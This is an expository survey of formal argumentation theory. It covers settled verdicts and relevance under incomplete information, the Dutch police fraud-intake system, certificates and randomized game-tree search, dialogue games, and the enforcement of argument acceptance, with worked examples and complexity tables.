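If the verdict is unsettled, at least one relevant element remains to ask about. When two completions give the claim different labels, we can turn one into the other by changing one element at a time. The label must change at some step, and the element changed at that step is relevant. An inquirer can therefore ask only about relevant elements, recompute which elements are relevant after each answer, and stop when none remain.

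The council would begin with $e$ or $f$ and never ask about $g$. If it learns that nobody will make the complaint, it can stop. If somebody does, it has only the photographs left to check.

Knowing which questions are relevant does not determine which to ask first. If $e$ and $f$ exist independently with probabilities $p_e$ and $p_f$, the council needs $1 + p_e$ questions on average when it starts with $e$, and $2 - p_f$ when it starts with $f$. With $p_e = 0.2$ and $p_f = 0.5$, these averages are 1.2 and 1.5, so the council should start with $e$, the complaint. Taking effort into account might reverse the order, because finding old photographs may be much easier than canvassing residents.

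### How hard the two problems are

Deciding whether a claim is settled as "in" is the same problem as deciding necessary acceptance, so it has the same complexity. Deciding whether a claim is settled as "out" is equally hard, because we can add a new argument that only the claim attacks, and this argument is "in" exactly when the claim is "out". *Justification, stability and relevance* gives the following completeness results.

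| Semantics and label | Ordinary framework | Is the label settled? | Is a change relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| grounded, any label | P | coNP | NP |
| preferred, credulously in or out | NP | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| preferred, skeptically in or out | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Sigma_3^p$ |
| preferred, credulously undecided | $\Sigma_2^p$ | $\Pi_3^p$ | $\Sigma_3^p$ |
| preferred, skeptically undecided | coNP | coNP | $\Sigma_2^p$ |

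Under the grounded semantics, two completions that differ only in the element being tested can prove that the element is relevant. Such a proof is quick to check, so the problem is in NP.

Under the preferred semantics, deciding relevance to skeptical acceptance is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than deciding whether that acceptance is settled, because relevance adds a "there is" quantifier at the front, while the question of whether acceptance is settled adds another "for every".

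On a tree, computing relevance is as easy as computing possible and necessary acceptance. By the labelling rules, an uncertain argument is relevant exactly when it can be in and, at every later argument on its path of attacks to the claim, all the other attackers can be out or absent. The path from $g$ fails at $b_2$, because $d_2$ is certain and cannot be out. The path from $e$ passes, because $d_1$ and $b_1$ have no other attackers, and $b_2$, the other attacker of $c$, can be out. If the number of attacks on the path is even, adding the argument is relevant to "in", and if it is odd, removing it is.

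### Changes needed on every route

A change is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal way of settling a verdict. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* defines a stricter notion, strong relevance, for changes that every way of settling the verdict requires. Adding an element is strongly relevant if removing that element would make the desired verdict impossible.

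The definition concerns whether a given set of arguments is an extension, but it can be adapted to the label of a single argument. For the bridge, no change is strongly relevant to "in", because there are two routes to it with no step in common. The presence of the complaint and the absence of the photographs are both strongly relevant to "out", because $c$ is in if either condition fails, whatever else happens. A supporter of the repair can therefore rule out rejection by showing either that there is no complaint or that the photographs exist, while an opponent needs both the complaint and the absence of photographs.

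When a verdict has only two possible values, adding an element is relevant to one value exactly when removing it is relevant to the other. Strong relevance lacks this symmetry. In the bridge example, removing $f$ is strongly relevant to "out", but adding $f$ is relevant, not strongly relevant, to "in", because removing $e$ would have the same effect on the verdict.

For sets of arguments, deciding strong relevance takes polynomial time under the grounded, complete and stable semantics. Deciding ordinary relevance also takes polynomial time under the complete and stable semantics, but its exact complexity under the grounded semantics is open. These problems are easier than those for single arguments because the set is already given. Checking whether it is stable, for instance, only requires looking at attacks that start from or point to its members.

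### Fraud complaints at the Dutch police

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year. Odekerken (2024) explains in *Arguing with incomplete information* that the complaints arrive through an inflexible web form and often lack necessary facts, so analysts have to ask the complainants further questions. An automated intake system based on argumentation now asks some of these questions, and it stops when further answers can no longer change the verdict. According to *Justification, stability and relevance*, hundreds of people a day have used the system since its launch in September 2019.

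*Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified version of one of the system's rules. People who paid for a product, received nothing after a long enough wait and did not deal with a trusted web shop are usually victims of fraud. Suppose a citizen reports that an order has not arrived after three months but does not mention payment. The system asks whether they paid. If not, no further fact could make this a case of fraud, so it stops asking questions. If they did pay, it asks about the shop.

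The system uses a version of ASPIC+ in which new information arrives only as observations, which no argument can attack. It records that a statement is false by adding the statement's negation as an observation. It labels statements rather than individual arguments, and has a fourth label for statements that no argument supports.

In a second example, an investigator must decide whether a web shop is deceptive. An address that resembles a popular shop's is probably a deliberate misspelling, which suggests deception. Unrealistically low prices also suggest deception, while registration with a trustmark company suggests the opposite. At first, the investigator knows only that the address looks similar. The conclusion that the shop is deceptive is accepted but not settled, because the investigator might still find a trustmark registration or learn that the address is the company's own name.

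There are two minimal ways to settle the conclusion as accepted. One is to establish that the address is a misspelling and that the shop has no trustmark registration. The other is to establish that the prices are too low and that the shop has no registration. All three facts are relevant, and the missing registration is strongly relevant because it is part of both ways.

### Approximate and exact algorithms

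The researchers behind the intake system developed a fast approximate algorithm for detecting settled verdicts. Mailly and Rossit report that the number of steps in its first version grows at most with the square of the number of statements and rules. The algorithm is sound, so any verdict it reports as settled is settled, but it is incomplete and misses some settled verdicts. In an intake conversation, these misses lead to unnecessary questions but never to stopping too early.

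Odekerken and colleagues measured how often a later version of the algorithm makes this error. On test cases built from the police rules, it gave the wrong answer for 69 of 1,689 main conclusions, or about 4 per cent. On randomly generated rules the figure was 109 of 714,431.

They also wrote the first exact algorithms for this version of ASPIC+. The algorithms use answer set programming, in which a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for one. To test whether a conclusion is settled, the solver looks for a consistent set of additional observations that would change the conclusion's label.

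Relevance is harder to decide for observations than in an abstract framework, where one can fix every other element and compare two graphs. Leaving an observation out does not make it false, since it might still be added later, so the solver has to find a set of observations that settles the conclusion but would no longer settle it without the observation being tested. This makes relevance $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, compared with NP-complete for grounded relevance in abstract frameworks. Deciding whether a conclusion is settled remains coNP-complete.

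The relevance algorithm uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, as the SAT-based algorithms do, but it proposes sets of observations instead of completions. If further observations could still change the label, it adds them to the proposed set and discards every subset of the result, including the proposed set. If the conclusion is settled even without the observation under test, it discards all sets that contain the proposed one. In the web shop example, it might first propose the missing registration, a correctly spelled address and normal prices. These don't settle the conclusion as accepted, so the algorithm also discards the missing registration on its own. It might next propose the missing registration and a misspelled address, which do settle it. Since the misspelled address alone does not, the missing registration is relevant.

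The main results, with a limit of 600 seconds per case, were:

| Task | Equal rules | Rules of unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| label of every statement settled? police rules (60 statements) | 0.1 s on average | 0.1 s on average |
| the same, 5,000 random statements | 1.0 s on average | 25 of 75 cases solved |
| one observation relevant? police rules | 0.2 s on average, 4.8 s at most | 0.4 s on average, 13.6 s at most |
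| the same, 90 random statements | 21.8 s on average | 73 of 75 cases solved |
| the same, 150 random statements | 13 of 75 cases solved | 13 of 75 cases solved |

With 5,000 statements and equal rules, the approximate algorithm needed 82 seconds on average, so the exact one was both faster and more accurate. Computing relevance took longest when few facts were known, as at the start of an intake conversation. Odekerken and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are fast enough to run while a person waits. Their tests combined the police rules with randomly chosen facts, so they do not measure how many questions the exact method would save real complainants.

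Listing all the arguments that the rules could produce and treating them as an incomplete framework does not remove the need for the separate algorithms. If an argument is settled as "in" in that framework, its conclusion is settled too, but a conclusion can also be settled when no single argument for it is. In another of their examples, a web shop pretends to be old, has a page on a review site and has few reviews. If the shop registered recently, it is suspect because it pretends to be old. If it did not, it is suspect because an older shop should have more reviews. The shop is suspect either way, but no single argument for this conclusion survives in both cases.

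The abstract version can also make irrelevant questions seem relevant. A traveller is choosing between a train and a bicycle and wonders whether to wait for the weather forecast. Snow would rule out the bicycle, but it would also stop the trains, so no forecast can settle the decision in favour of the train. The abstract framework treats "it is snowing" and "snow has stopped the trains" as separate uncertain arguments. One of its completions therefore contains the first without the second, and in that completion the decision is to take the train. The forecast seems relevant only because the framework includes this impossible case.

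### If the list of future arguments is incomplete

All these tests require a list of every argument that could still appear. The police system nearly meets this requirement because it has a fixed set of 43 rules and 30 statements that it can ask about. Mailly and Rossit concede that a fully known universe is too strong an assumption in some settings. They propose allowing uncertain attacks as well, but this still requires a list of the possible arguments and attacks.

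Without such a list, there may be no argument whose acceptance is settled. This happens if any argument could receive a new attacker that nothing attacks. The following short proof is not from the papers above.

1. Let $c$ be any claim, and take a completion with a new argument $x$ that attacks $c$ and that nothing attacks.
2. Every grounded, complete, preferred or stable extension of this completion contains $x$, because $x$ has no attackers.
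3. No extension contains both $x$ and $c$, so $c$ is not accepted in this completion and is therefore not necessarily accepted.

The proof applies to credulous and skeptical acceptance, though under the stable semantics only to the stricter version of skeptical acceptance. The argument $x$ needs to be unanswered only in this completion and may have an answer in another.

Rejection is no more final than acceptance if a new argument may attack several old ones. A rejected claim becomes accepted when a new, unattacked argument attacks all of its attackers, unless the claim attacks itself. If new arguments can attack any existing ones, the verdict on any claim that does not attack itself can still change, however many arguments already support it.

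One reply is to fix the set of rules and possible observations and state it along with the verdict. "Settled" then means settled relative to that set. This is reasonable when a statute or a fixed procedure determines what counts, as in the fraud intake, where the legal definition of fraud guides the decision. It is less secure when an opponent can do something the set doesn't cover. Odekerken notes that the makers of fraudulent web shops adapt to the procedures for taking their shops offline. A new kind of deception could require a rule that the system does not have.

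Another option is to restrict which arguments new arguments may attack. If no new argument can attack $c$, $d_1$ or $d_2$, then $c$ is settled as in, however many arguments appear elsewhere. The replies $d_1$ and $d_2$ have no attackers and can gain none, so they stay in and keep both objections out, and $c$ gains no other attackers. The council would then need to list three protected arguments instead of everything anyone might say. Protecting only the two replies would not be enough, because a third objection could still attack $c$.

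The police system protects observations in this way, but it also depends on its closed list of rules. No argument can attack an observed misspelling, but the step from misspelling to deception can be attacked unless the trustmark registration is missing. The missing registration removes the only way to argue for the opposite conclusion. Because observations are protected, no argument within the system can correct a complainant's mistake about a fact.

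Where neither restriction is realistic, the inquirer can settle for a weaker guarantee, such as a probability that the verdict will survive. For example, let each of the five original arguments about the bridge independently receive a new, unanswered attacker with probability $\delta$, and leave out $e$, $f$ and $g$. An objection is in only if it has no new attacker and its reply has one, which has probability $\delta(1-\delta)$. The claim is in if it has no new attacker itself and both objections are out:

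$$P(c \text{ is in}) = (1-\delta)\bigl(1 - \delta(1-\delta)\bigr)^2$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ this is about 0.86, and with $\delta = 0.1$ it is about 0.75. A value for $\delta$ is hard to justify, because $\delta$ describes arguments that nobody has thought of yet. A long search that found no new objection would be some evidence for a low value, if the searchers were able and motivated to find one.

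## How much of an argument tree must be examined to settle its root

A dispute may be too large for anyone to read, even when nobody can add anything to it. Suppose the arguments form a finished tree in which every argument has two attackers, down to the leaves at depth 20. The $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves are statements short enough for a judge to check one at a time. A leaf is in if it passes and out if it fails, as though an unanswered fact attacked it. The labelling rules then fix every other label, including the root claim's.

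### Certificates

A certificate is a part of the tree that fixes the root's label regardless of what the rest contains. By the labelling rules, a certificate that an argument is in must show that every attacker is out, while a certificate that it is out need only show that one attacker is in.

If the bridge dispute includes the complaint about the inspector, $e$, but not the photographs, $f$, then the line $e \rightarrow d_1 \rightarrow b_1 \rightarrow c$ is a certificate that $c$ is out. The certificate does not include the objection about cost or the reply to it.

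If the root of the 20-level tree is in, a certificate must include both of the root's attackers, then one accepted attacker of each, then both attackers of each of those, and so on. The number of arguments doubles at every second level, so the certificate includes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. If the root is out, the doubling starts one level later, but the certificate still includes 1,024 leaves. That is the square root of the total number of leaves, or about 0.1% of them.

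A single line of debate, from the root to one leaf, shows that the defender of the claim could answer one series of ten choices by the opponent. The certificate contains a line for each of the 1,024 possible series. If a false certificate has one leaf that fails the check, a randomly chosen line has one chance in 1,024 of ending there, but a skilled opponent would steer towards it.

### Searching without help

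A judge who has no certificate must search for one, and the standard method for game trees is alpha-beta search, which tracks the result each side can already force and skips any move that cannot improve on it. With only two possible results, the judge stops reading an argument's attackers as soon as one is found to be in. The search reads 1,024 leaves in the best order and all of them in the worst. Magniez, Nayak and colleagues (2013), in *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority*, note that for any deterministic method, some assignment of labels to the leaves forces the judge to read every leaf.

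Examining attackers in random order can reduce how much of the tree must be examined. Ali Khan and Neininger (2004), in *Probabilistic Analysis for Randomized Game Tree Evaluation*, analyse an algorithm by Snir that picks one of the two attackers by a coin toss, evaluates it completely, and turns to the other only if necessary. In the hardest case for a two-level tree with four leaves, the root is in, and each of its attackers has one leaf that is in and one that is out. The leaf that is in is examined first half the time, so settling each attacker takes 1.5 leaves on average and settling the root takes three.

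In a deeper tree a wrong pick costs more, because the judge has to evaluate a whole subtree before discovering that it was no use. Let $x$ and $y$ be the average numbers of in and out arguments that the search evaluates at some even level of the hardest tree. Two levels further down, the numbers are

$$x' = 2x + \tfrac{1}{2}y, \qquad y' = x + \tfrac{9}{4}y$$

In the long run, both grow by a factor of $(17+\sqrt{33})/8 \approx 2.843$ every two levels. Over the same two levels the number of leaves in the tree grows by a factor of 4, so with $n$ leaves the cost grows as $n^{\alpha}$, where

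$$\alpha = \log_4 \frac{17+\sqrt{33}}{8} = \log_2 \frac{1+\sqrt{33}}{4} \approx 0.754$$

The exponent alone gives an estimate of about 34,500 leaves for the 20-level tree. Ali Khan and Neininger also give the exact worst-case average, which is about 38,270.

| What the judge does | Leaves read | Share of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| follows one line of debate | 1 | 0.0001% |
| checks a certificate that someone else supplies | 1,024 | 0.1% |
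| searches in random order, worst-case average | 38,270 | 3.6% |
| searches in a fixed order, worst case | 1,048,576 | 100% |

Their variance formula puts the standard deviation at roughly 10,600 leaves, so an unlucky search may take noticeably longer.

No randomized method improves the exponent for these trees. Saks and Wigderson proved a matching lower bound in *Probabilistic Boolean Decision Trees and the Complexity of Evaluating Game Trees* (1986), and according to Magniez and colleagues, Santha extended it to methods that may give a wrong answer with a fixed probability below one half. For trees of any shape, Heiman and Wigderson proved a weaker bound of $n^{0.51}$ in *Randomized vs. deterministic decision tree complexity for read-once Boolean functions* (1991). In the 20-level tree, a helper who knows where the certificate is can therefore reduce the number of leaves the judge reads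 by a factor of about 37. The judge doesn't have to trust the helper, because the judge can check every leaf of the certificate.

### Dialogue games and winning strategies

Researchers in argumentation describe certificates as strategies in a game between a proponent, who states the claim, and an opponent. *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) surveys several versions. The players take turns, each attacking the other's last argument. A sequence of these moves is called a dispute, and a player who cannot reply loses it. Players may also return to an earlier point and start a new dispute from there.

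The opponent may raise every attacker of every argument that the proponent uses, and the proponent must answer each one, but needs only one good answer per attacker. A winning strategy for the proponent is a finite set of disputes, all won by the proponent, that together cover every legal attack on the proponent's arguments. On a tree, such a strategy is the same as a certificate that the root is in.

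The proponent can win a single dispute even when the root is out. In the bridge dispute with $e$ but not $f$, suppose the opponent raises the cost of repair, $b_2$, and the proponent answers with $d_2$. The opponent has no reply and loses. But $c$ is out, because the opponent could have raised the corrosion instead and won with $e$.

Graphs with cycles need a rule about repeating arguments, and the rule depends on the semantics. Suppose two witnesses each call the other unreliable, and the proponent relies on the first.

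- In the grounded game, the proponent may not repeat an argument within a dispute. The opponent answers with the second witness, the proponent can't bring back the first, and the opponent wins.
- In the game for credulous acceptance under the preferred semantics, the opponent may not repeat an argument. The proponent brings back the first witness, and the opponent has nothing left to say.

These outcomes are the right ones, since each witness belongs to a preferred extension and neither belongs to the grounded extension.

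The credulous game also needs a check across disputes. In the earlier example, the objections were that the town cannot afford the repair ($p$) and that the work would close the crossing all summer ($q$). The county's grant $x$ answers $p$, and working one lane at a time, $n$, answers $q$. Now suppose $x$ and $n$ attack each other because the town can't have both. The proponent can still win the dispute about money with $x$ and the dispute about the closure with $n$, even though no admissible set contains $c$. Modgil and Caminada therefore require that the proponent's arguments across the whole strategy be conflict-free. In the grounded game this holds automatically, because nothing restricts the opponent's attacks.

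### When one won discussion is enough

A winning strategy repeats an argument each time a different dispute reaches it, so it can be far larger than the graph. For example, suppose $a_0$ has two attackers and $a_1$ attacks both of them. Suppose $a_1$ also has two attackers, $a_2$ attacks both of those, and the pattern continues to $a_{10}$. The graph has 31 arguments, but a winning strategy for $a_0$ contains 1,024 disputes.

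Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, avoids the repetition by letting the opponent give ground during the game. The proponent asserts that an argument has to be in. The opponent suggests an attacker that might not be out. Once the opponent has conceded an argument against that attacker, he must retract it, and once he has retracted every attacker of an argument, he must concede the argument. The discussion of the original bridge dispute runs as follows:

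1. The proponent asserts $c$, the opponent suggests $b_1$, and the proponent answers with $d_1$.
2. Nothing attacks $d_1$, so the opponent concedes it and retracts $b_1$.
3. The opponent suggests $b_2$, and the proponent answers with $d_2$.
4. The opponent concedes $d_2$, retracts $b_2$ and concedes $c$.

That is ten moves for five arguments. If the proponent chooses replies well, the game takes two moves for each argument it uses, so the 31-argument graph takes 62. A single win proves that the claim is in the grounded extension, because the opponent cannot concede an argument while any of its attackers still stands. A loss alone does not show that the claim is outside the extension, since the proponent may have picked a bad reply when a good one was available.

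There is no saving for the 20-level tree, which has no shared arguments. Certifying that the root is in takes 4,093 arguments, including those above the leaves, and the discussion would take 8,186 moves.

Both kinds of game assume that the players know the graph. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2014) have two agents build it as they talk, by stating rules, assumptions and what would contradict those assumptions. They prove that if a dialogue meets certain conditions, its claim is acceptable under the grounded, admissible or ideal semantics (the ideal semantics accepts only admissible sets that lie inside every preferred extension). The theorem covers only the framework built from what the agents have said. An attacker that neither agent mentioned could still make the claim unacceptable, and Fan and Toni allow for agents who make up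 rules.

### Which branches can stay closed

Exact pruning skips parts of a graph that cannot affect the result of a game, so it introduces no error. In the simplest case, which alpha-beta search also uses, players who have found one accepted attacker of an argument can skip its other attackers. Modgil and Caminada describe further cases that depend on the rules of the game. In the grounded game, the proponent can skip any reply that is attacked by the argument it answers, because the opponent would repeat that argument and the proponent could not repeat the reply. In the credulous game, the opponent can skip any argument that one of the proponent's earlier arguments attacks.

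With the last shortcut, the dispute no longer shows how the proponent's argument survives the attack that the opponent skipped, so a reader learns less about why the claim is acceptable.

If several certificates exist, the one with the quickest win may not be the smallest. Suppose the proponent can answer an objection in two ways. The first reply has three attackers, each with an unanswerable rebuttal, so the line ends after two more moves but the certificate for the reply contains seven arguments. The second reply starts a single line of four more moves, and its certificate contains five arguments. Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher show in *Winning by Numbers* that the length of the quickest forced win can be computed in time proportional to the size of the graph. They also report that checking whether a certificate is as small as possible is coNP-complete, so the certificate that gives a judge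 the least to read may be hard to find. On a tree, finding it is easy, since one can add up the sizes from the leaves.

Pruning matters especially in defeasible logic programming, which answers a query by building a tree of arguments and counterarguments, called a dialectical tree, from strict and defeasible rules. The system must construct each counterargument from the rules before labelling it, so pruning a branch avoids both constructing and labelling the arguments in it.

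A heuristic that guesses which attacker to open first affects the running time but never the answer. Consider the 20-level tree in its hardest form, where the root is in and every rejected argument has exactly one accepted attacker. If the guess is right 90 per cent of the time, independently at each argument, the average number of leaves examined falls from 38,270 to about 2,370. This follows from the labelling rules, but real programs will have other shapes. A heuristic that discards unpromising arguments unread, however, can change the answer. In the bridge dispute, it might well discard the minor-looking complaint $e$, which decides the case when $f$ is absent.

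### Cutting the tree at a fixed depth

Modgil and Caminada suggest representing a reasoner's limited resources as limits on the breadth and depth of the tree. With a depth limit, the arguments at the cut have no visible attackers, so the labelling rules accept them all, even if deeper arguments attack them.

If the 20-level tree is cut at level 6, the labels alternate up to the root, as in the attack chain, so the root is in, whereas a cut at level 7 makes it out. The million leaves affect neither result, and branching does not prevent this. Only lines that end before the cut carry any information about the root.

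The bridge dispute has such lines. With both $e$ and $f$ present, the longest line is $c$, $b_1$, $d_1$, $e$, $f$, and the line through $b_2$ ends at $d_2$. The table gives the label of $c$ for each cut, first when the arguments at the cut count as accepted and then when they count as unknown. The last two columns add $d_3$ (an X-ray found sound steel), the second reply to the corrosion objection.

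| Cut at level | Accepted at the cut | Unknown at the cut | With X-ray, accepted | With X-ray, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | unknown | in | unknown |
| 1 | out | unknown | out | unknown |
| 2 | in | unknown | in | unknown |
| 3 | out | unknown | in | in |
| 4 | in | unknown | in | in |
| 5 | in | in | in | in |

Marking the arguments at the cut as unknown removes the false verdicts. This is easy to do with existing software, by making each of those arguments attack itself and computing the grounded labelling. On a tree, the root is then labelled in or out exactly when its label is settled, and undecided otherwise. On a graph with shared arguments, the method can leave the root undecided even when its label is settled. In the original version of the grant example, where $x$ attacks both $p$ and $n$, the repair fails with or without the grant, but marking $x$ as unknown leaves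 the claim undecided.

However, this remedy may never give any answer other than "unknown". In the 20-level tree, where no line ends early, every cut above the leaves gives that answer.

A judge could instead assess the arguments at the cut directly. At level 1 this means deciding whether the steel is too corroded to repair, which is the hard question the dispute was supposed to break down. At level 4 it means deciding whether a report contains certain photographs, which anyone can look up. Going deeper helps if the questions get easier quickly enough. Suppose the judge mislabels each argument at the cut with probability 5 per cent, independently, in a tree where every rejected argument has exactly one accepted attacker. The error rate two levels higher is then about 9 per cent. Small error rates roughly double with every two levels up the tree, so a cut two levels deeper is worthwhile only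 if it at least halves the judge's error rate on each question.

The remaining option is to drop the fixed limit and continue until the verdict is settled. With the X-ray, the council can stop as soon as it knows that nothing attacks $d_2$ or $d_3$, and need not examine the dispute about where the inspector stood. Without the X-ray, it has to follow that dispute to the end. In the 20-level tree, any procedure of this kind must read at least 1,024 leaves before it can stop, and it may run out of time first.

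These remedies work better together than separately. If time runs out, the council can mark the open arguments as unknown, find out which of them could still change the verdict, and ask the judge to assess only those. When the tree for the bridge without the X-ray is cut at level 3, only $e$ could still change the verdict, so the judge only has to decide whether the complaint about the inspector holds up.

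## Enforcement: what must be added to get an argument accepted

Enforcement means changing a framework so that a chosen argument or set of arguments becomes accepted. A party to a dispute faces this problem when it knows which verdict it wants and has to decide what to say. Baumann and Brewka posed the problem in their 2010 paper, where they also distinguished the kinds of expansion.

In the bridge dispute, each side needs to add only one argument with one attack. The opponents state $e$ to get $c$ rejected, and the supporters state $f$ to get $c$ accepted again. In other disputes, one side may need to add more than the other, and sometimes no addition can achieve the result a side wants.

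### Success, and the changes allowed

*Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* (Baumann, Doutre and colleagues, 2021) surveys several versions of the problem. Non-strict enforcement only requires the chosen set to be part of an extension, while strict enforcement requires it to be exactly an extension. Adding $e$ enforces $\{b_1\}$ non-strictly, because the new extension is $\{b_1, d_2, e\}$.

The versions also differ in which changes they allow. An expansion deletes nothing, whereas a local update keeps the same arguments but may add or delete attacks between them. Deleting an attack corresponds to persuading everyone that one argument doesn't count against another.

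Status enforcement starts with a list of arguments that must end up accepted and a list of arguments that must not. In its credulous form, each argument on the first list must belong to at least one extension, but not necessarily the same one, so two arguments can both be accepted even if one attacks the other. For example, suppose a new argument and $d_1$ attack each other. One preferred extension then contains $d_1$ and $c$, and another contains the new argument and $b_1$. Both $b_1$ and $c$ are credulously accepted, though no extension contains both.

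Changing the semantics can also get an argument accepted. Baumann and colleagues compare this to moving a case from criminal to civil law, where the required evidence is different. In an earlier variant of the bridge dispute, where $b_1$ and $d_1$ attack each other, switching from the grounded to the preferred semantics is enough to get $c$ credulously accepted.

### What additions can and cannot achieve

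No expansion can enforce a set with an internal attack. Expansions delete nothing, so the attack remains, and every extension must be conflict-free. In the bridge dispute, for example, no addition can produce an extension that contains both $b_1$ and $c$.

Conflict within the desired set is the only obstacle to non-strict enforcement. If a set $C$ is conflict-free, it is enough to add one new argument $x$ that attacks every existing argument outside $C$. Nothing attacks $x$, so $x is in and every old argument outside $C$ is out. All the attackers of $C$ are outside $C$, so its members are in. The set $C \cup \{x\}$ is then the grounded extension and a stable extension. This result holds for all four semantics, but an argument that attacks everything outside $C$ would be rare in practice.

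Strict enforcement is more demanding. If $C$ doesn't already defend itself, adding new arguments can't make it an extension on its own, because the arguments defending it would be outside $C$. The objection $b_1$ doesn't counter $d_1$'s attack. Either $e$ attacks $d_1$ and joins the extension, or $b_1$ must attack $d_1$ itself, which means adding an attack between old arguments.

Weak expansions cannot help under any of the four semantics, because no new argument in them attacks an old one.

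Allowing any change to the attacks removes all these obstacles. For any non-empty set, one can delete every existing attack and add attacks from the set's members to every argument outside it. Deletions alone are not always enough. In the bridge dispute, $\{c\}$ is a stable extension only if $c$ attacks the other four arguments, but the claim $c$ attacks nothing, and deletions cannot add attacks.

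The number of changes a party must make depends on the semantics and on whether enforcement is strict. The table gives the smallest number of attacks a party must add or delete in the original bridge dispute to enforce $\{b_1\}$ without adding arguments. The numbers follow directly from the definitions.

| Semantics | $b_1$ is part of an extension | $\{b_1\}$ is exactly an extension |
|---|---|---|
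| admissible sets | 1 | 1 |
| complete | 1 | 2 |
| preferred | 1 | 2 |
| grounded | 1 | 3 |
| stable | 1 | 3 |

Adding an attack from $b_1$ on $d_1$ makes $\{b_1\}$ admissible. It is not yet complete, because a complete extension must contain every unattacked argument, including $d_2$. With one more change, making $d_2$ attack itself, $\{b_1\}$ becomes both complete and preferred. The grounded semantics also requires deleting the attack from $d_1$ on $b_1$, since a grounded extension has to start from an unattacked argument. The stable semantics requires adding attacks from $b_1$ on $b_2$, $d_1$ and $d_2$.

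### Counting the attacks

The construction with $x$ may use many more attacks than necessary. Baumann's *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?* studies the minimum change needed, measured by the number of attacks that are in exactly one of the two frameworks. Adding arguments does not count as change, because an argument that neither attacks anything nor is attacked has no effect on a conflict.

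For non-strict enforcement by expansion under the complete and preferred semantics, the minimum is

$$\min_{C'} \bigl|\{a \in AR : a \text{ attacks } C' \text{ and } C' \text{ does not attack } a\}\bigr|$$

where $C'$ ranges over the conflict-free sets that contain $C$. In other words, one picks a set of old arguments to stand together and counts the attackers that they cannot answer themselves.

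This many attacks are enough because one new argument can attack all the unanswered attackers. To see that fewer are not enough, take any successful expansion and let $C'$ be the set of old arguments in the resulting extension. The extension must attack each unanswered attacker of $C'$. These attacks are new and have different targets, so the expansion must add at least one attack for each unanswered attacker.

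Consider the bridge dispute after the opponents have stated $e$, when the supporters want $c$ accepted again.

| Arguments that stand together | Attackers they cannot answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | $b_1$, $b_2$ | 2 |
| $c$, $d_2$ | $b_1$ | 1 |
| $c$, $d_1$, $d_2$ | $e$ | 1 |

The minimum is 1, which the supporters can achieve either by answering $e$ with the photographs or by giving up on the inspection and answering $b_1$ with something new, such as the X-ray.

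Refuting an argument further from the claim can require fewer new attacks. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, $b$ and $c$ attack the claim $a$, $d$ attacks both $b$ and $c$, and $e$ attacks $d$. Refuting $b$ and $c$ separately takes two new attacks, but a single attack on $e$ is enough, because it restores $d$, which then defeats both $b$ and $c$.

Under the stable semantics, the formula counts every argument outside $C'$ that $C'$ does not attack, even those that do not attack $C'$. In either case, allowing new attacks between old arguments does not lower the minimum.

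The possible values depend on the changes allowed:

- With weak expansions, the cost is 0 if the set is already part of an extension and infinite otherwise.
- With strong, normal or arbitrary expansions, it is infinite if the set has an internal attack. Otherwise it is at most the number of arguments outside the set.
- With deletions allowed as well, it is always finite. It is at most the number of attacks inside the set plus the number of arguments outside it.

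Enforcing $\{b_1, c\}$ in the original bridge dispute takes two changes if deletions are allowed. One can delete the attack from $b_1$ on $c$ and answer $d_1$, while $d_2$ counters $b_2$.

Frameworks with the same extensions can differ in how many attacks it takes to get an argument accepted. Baumann gives two frameworks that differ only in whether $a_3$ attacks $a_1$. Both have $\{a_2\}$ as their only preferred extension, but getting $a_1$ accepted takes one attack in the first and two in the second.

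It can also take more attacks to get a claim accepted than to stop it being accepted. A claim with ten unrelated, unanswered objections may need ten new attacks before it is accepted, but one unanswered attack on a claim is always enough to remove its acceptance. If a party can make such attacks freely, the number needed to overturn a verdict doesn't measure how well supported the verdict is.

The number of additions needed is more informative if some arguments are protected from attack. Suppose the root of the 20-level tree from the previous section is in, and new arguments may attack only leaves. If every rejected argument has exactly one accepted attacker, refuting a single well-chosen leaf reverses the root's label. If both attackers of every rejected argument are accepted, a party has to refute both to get that argument accepted. The number of refutations then grows with the number of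 leaves in a certificate and reaches 1,024. Under the labelling rules, two trees of the same size and with the same verdict can therefore differ by a factor of about a thousand in how many leaves must be refuted to change the verdict.

### Finding the cheapest change

It is easy to decide whether additions can enforce a set non-strictly, since one only has to check for attacks within the set. Finding the fewest changes needed is usually much harder. Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem in 2015, with the arguments fixed and any change to the attacks allowed. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation* (Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2017) classified nearly all the variants of that problem. The table shows the complexity of deciding whether at most $k$ changes are enough.

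| Semantics | Exactly an extension | Part of an extension |
|---|---|---|
| admissible sets, stable | P | NP-complete |
| complete, grounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| preferred | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete |
| semi-stable | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

For admissible sets and the stable semantics, the strict version is easier because the whole extension is given, so each defect can be repaired separately. To make a set admissible, one deletes every attack inside it and adds one attack on each outside attacker that the set does not already attack. These changes are all necessary, and together they are sufficient. In the non-strict version, one must also choose which other arguments to include in the extension. With $k = 0$, the problem is to decide whether the target is already part of an extension, which is NP-complete for a single argument.

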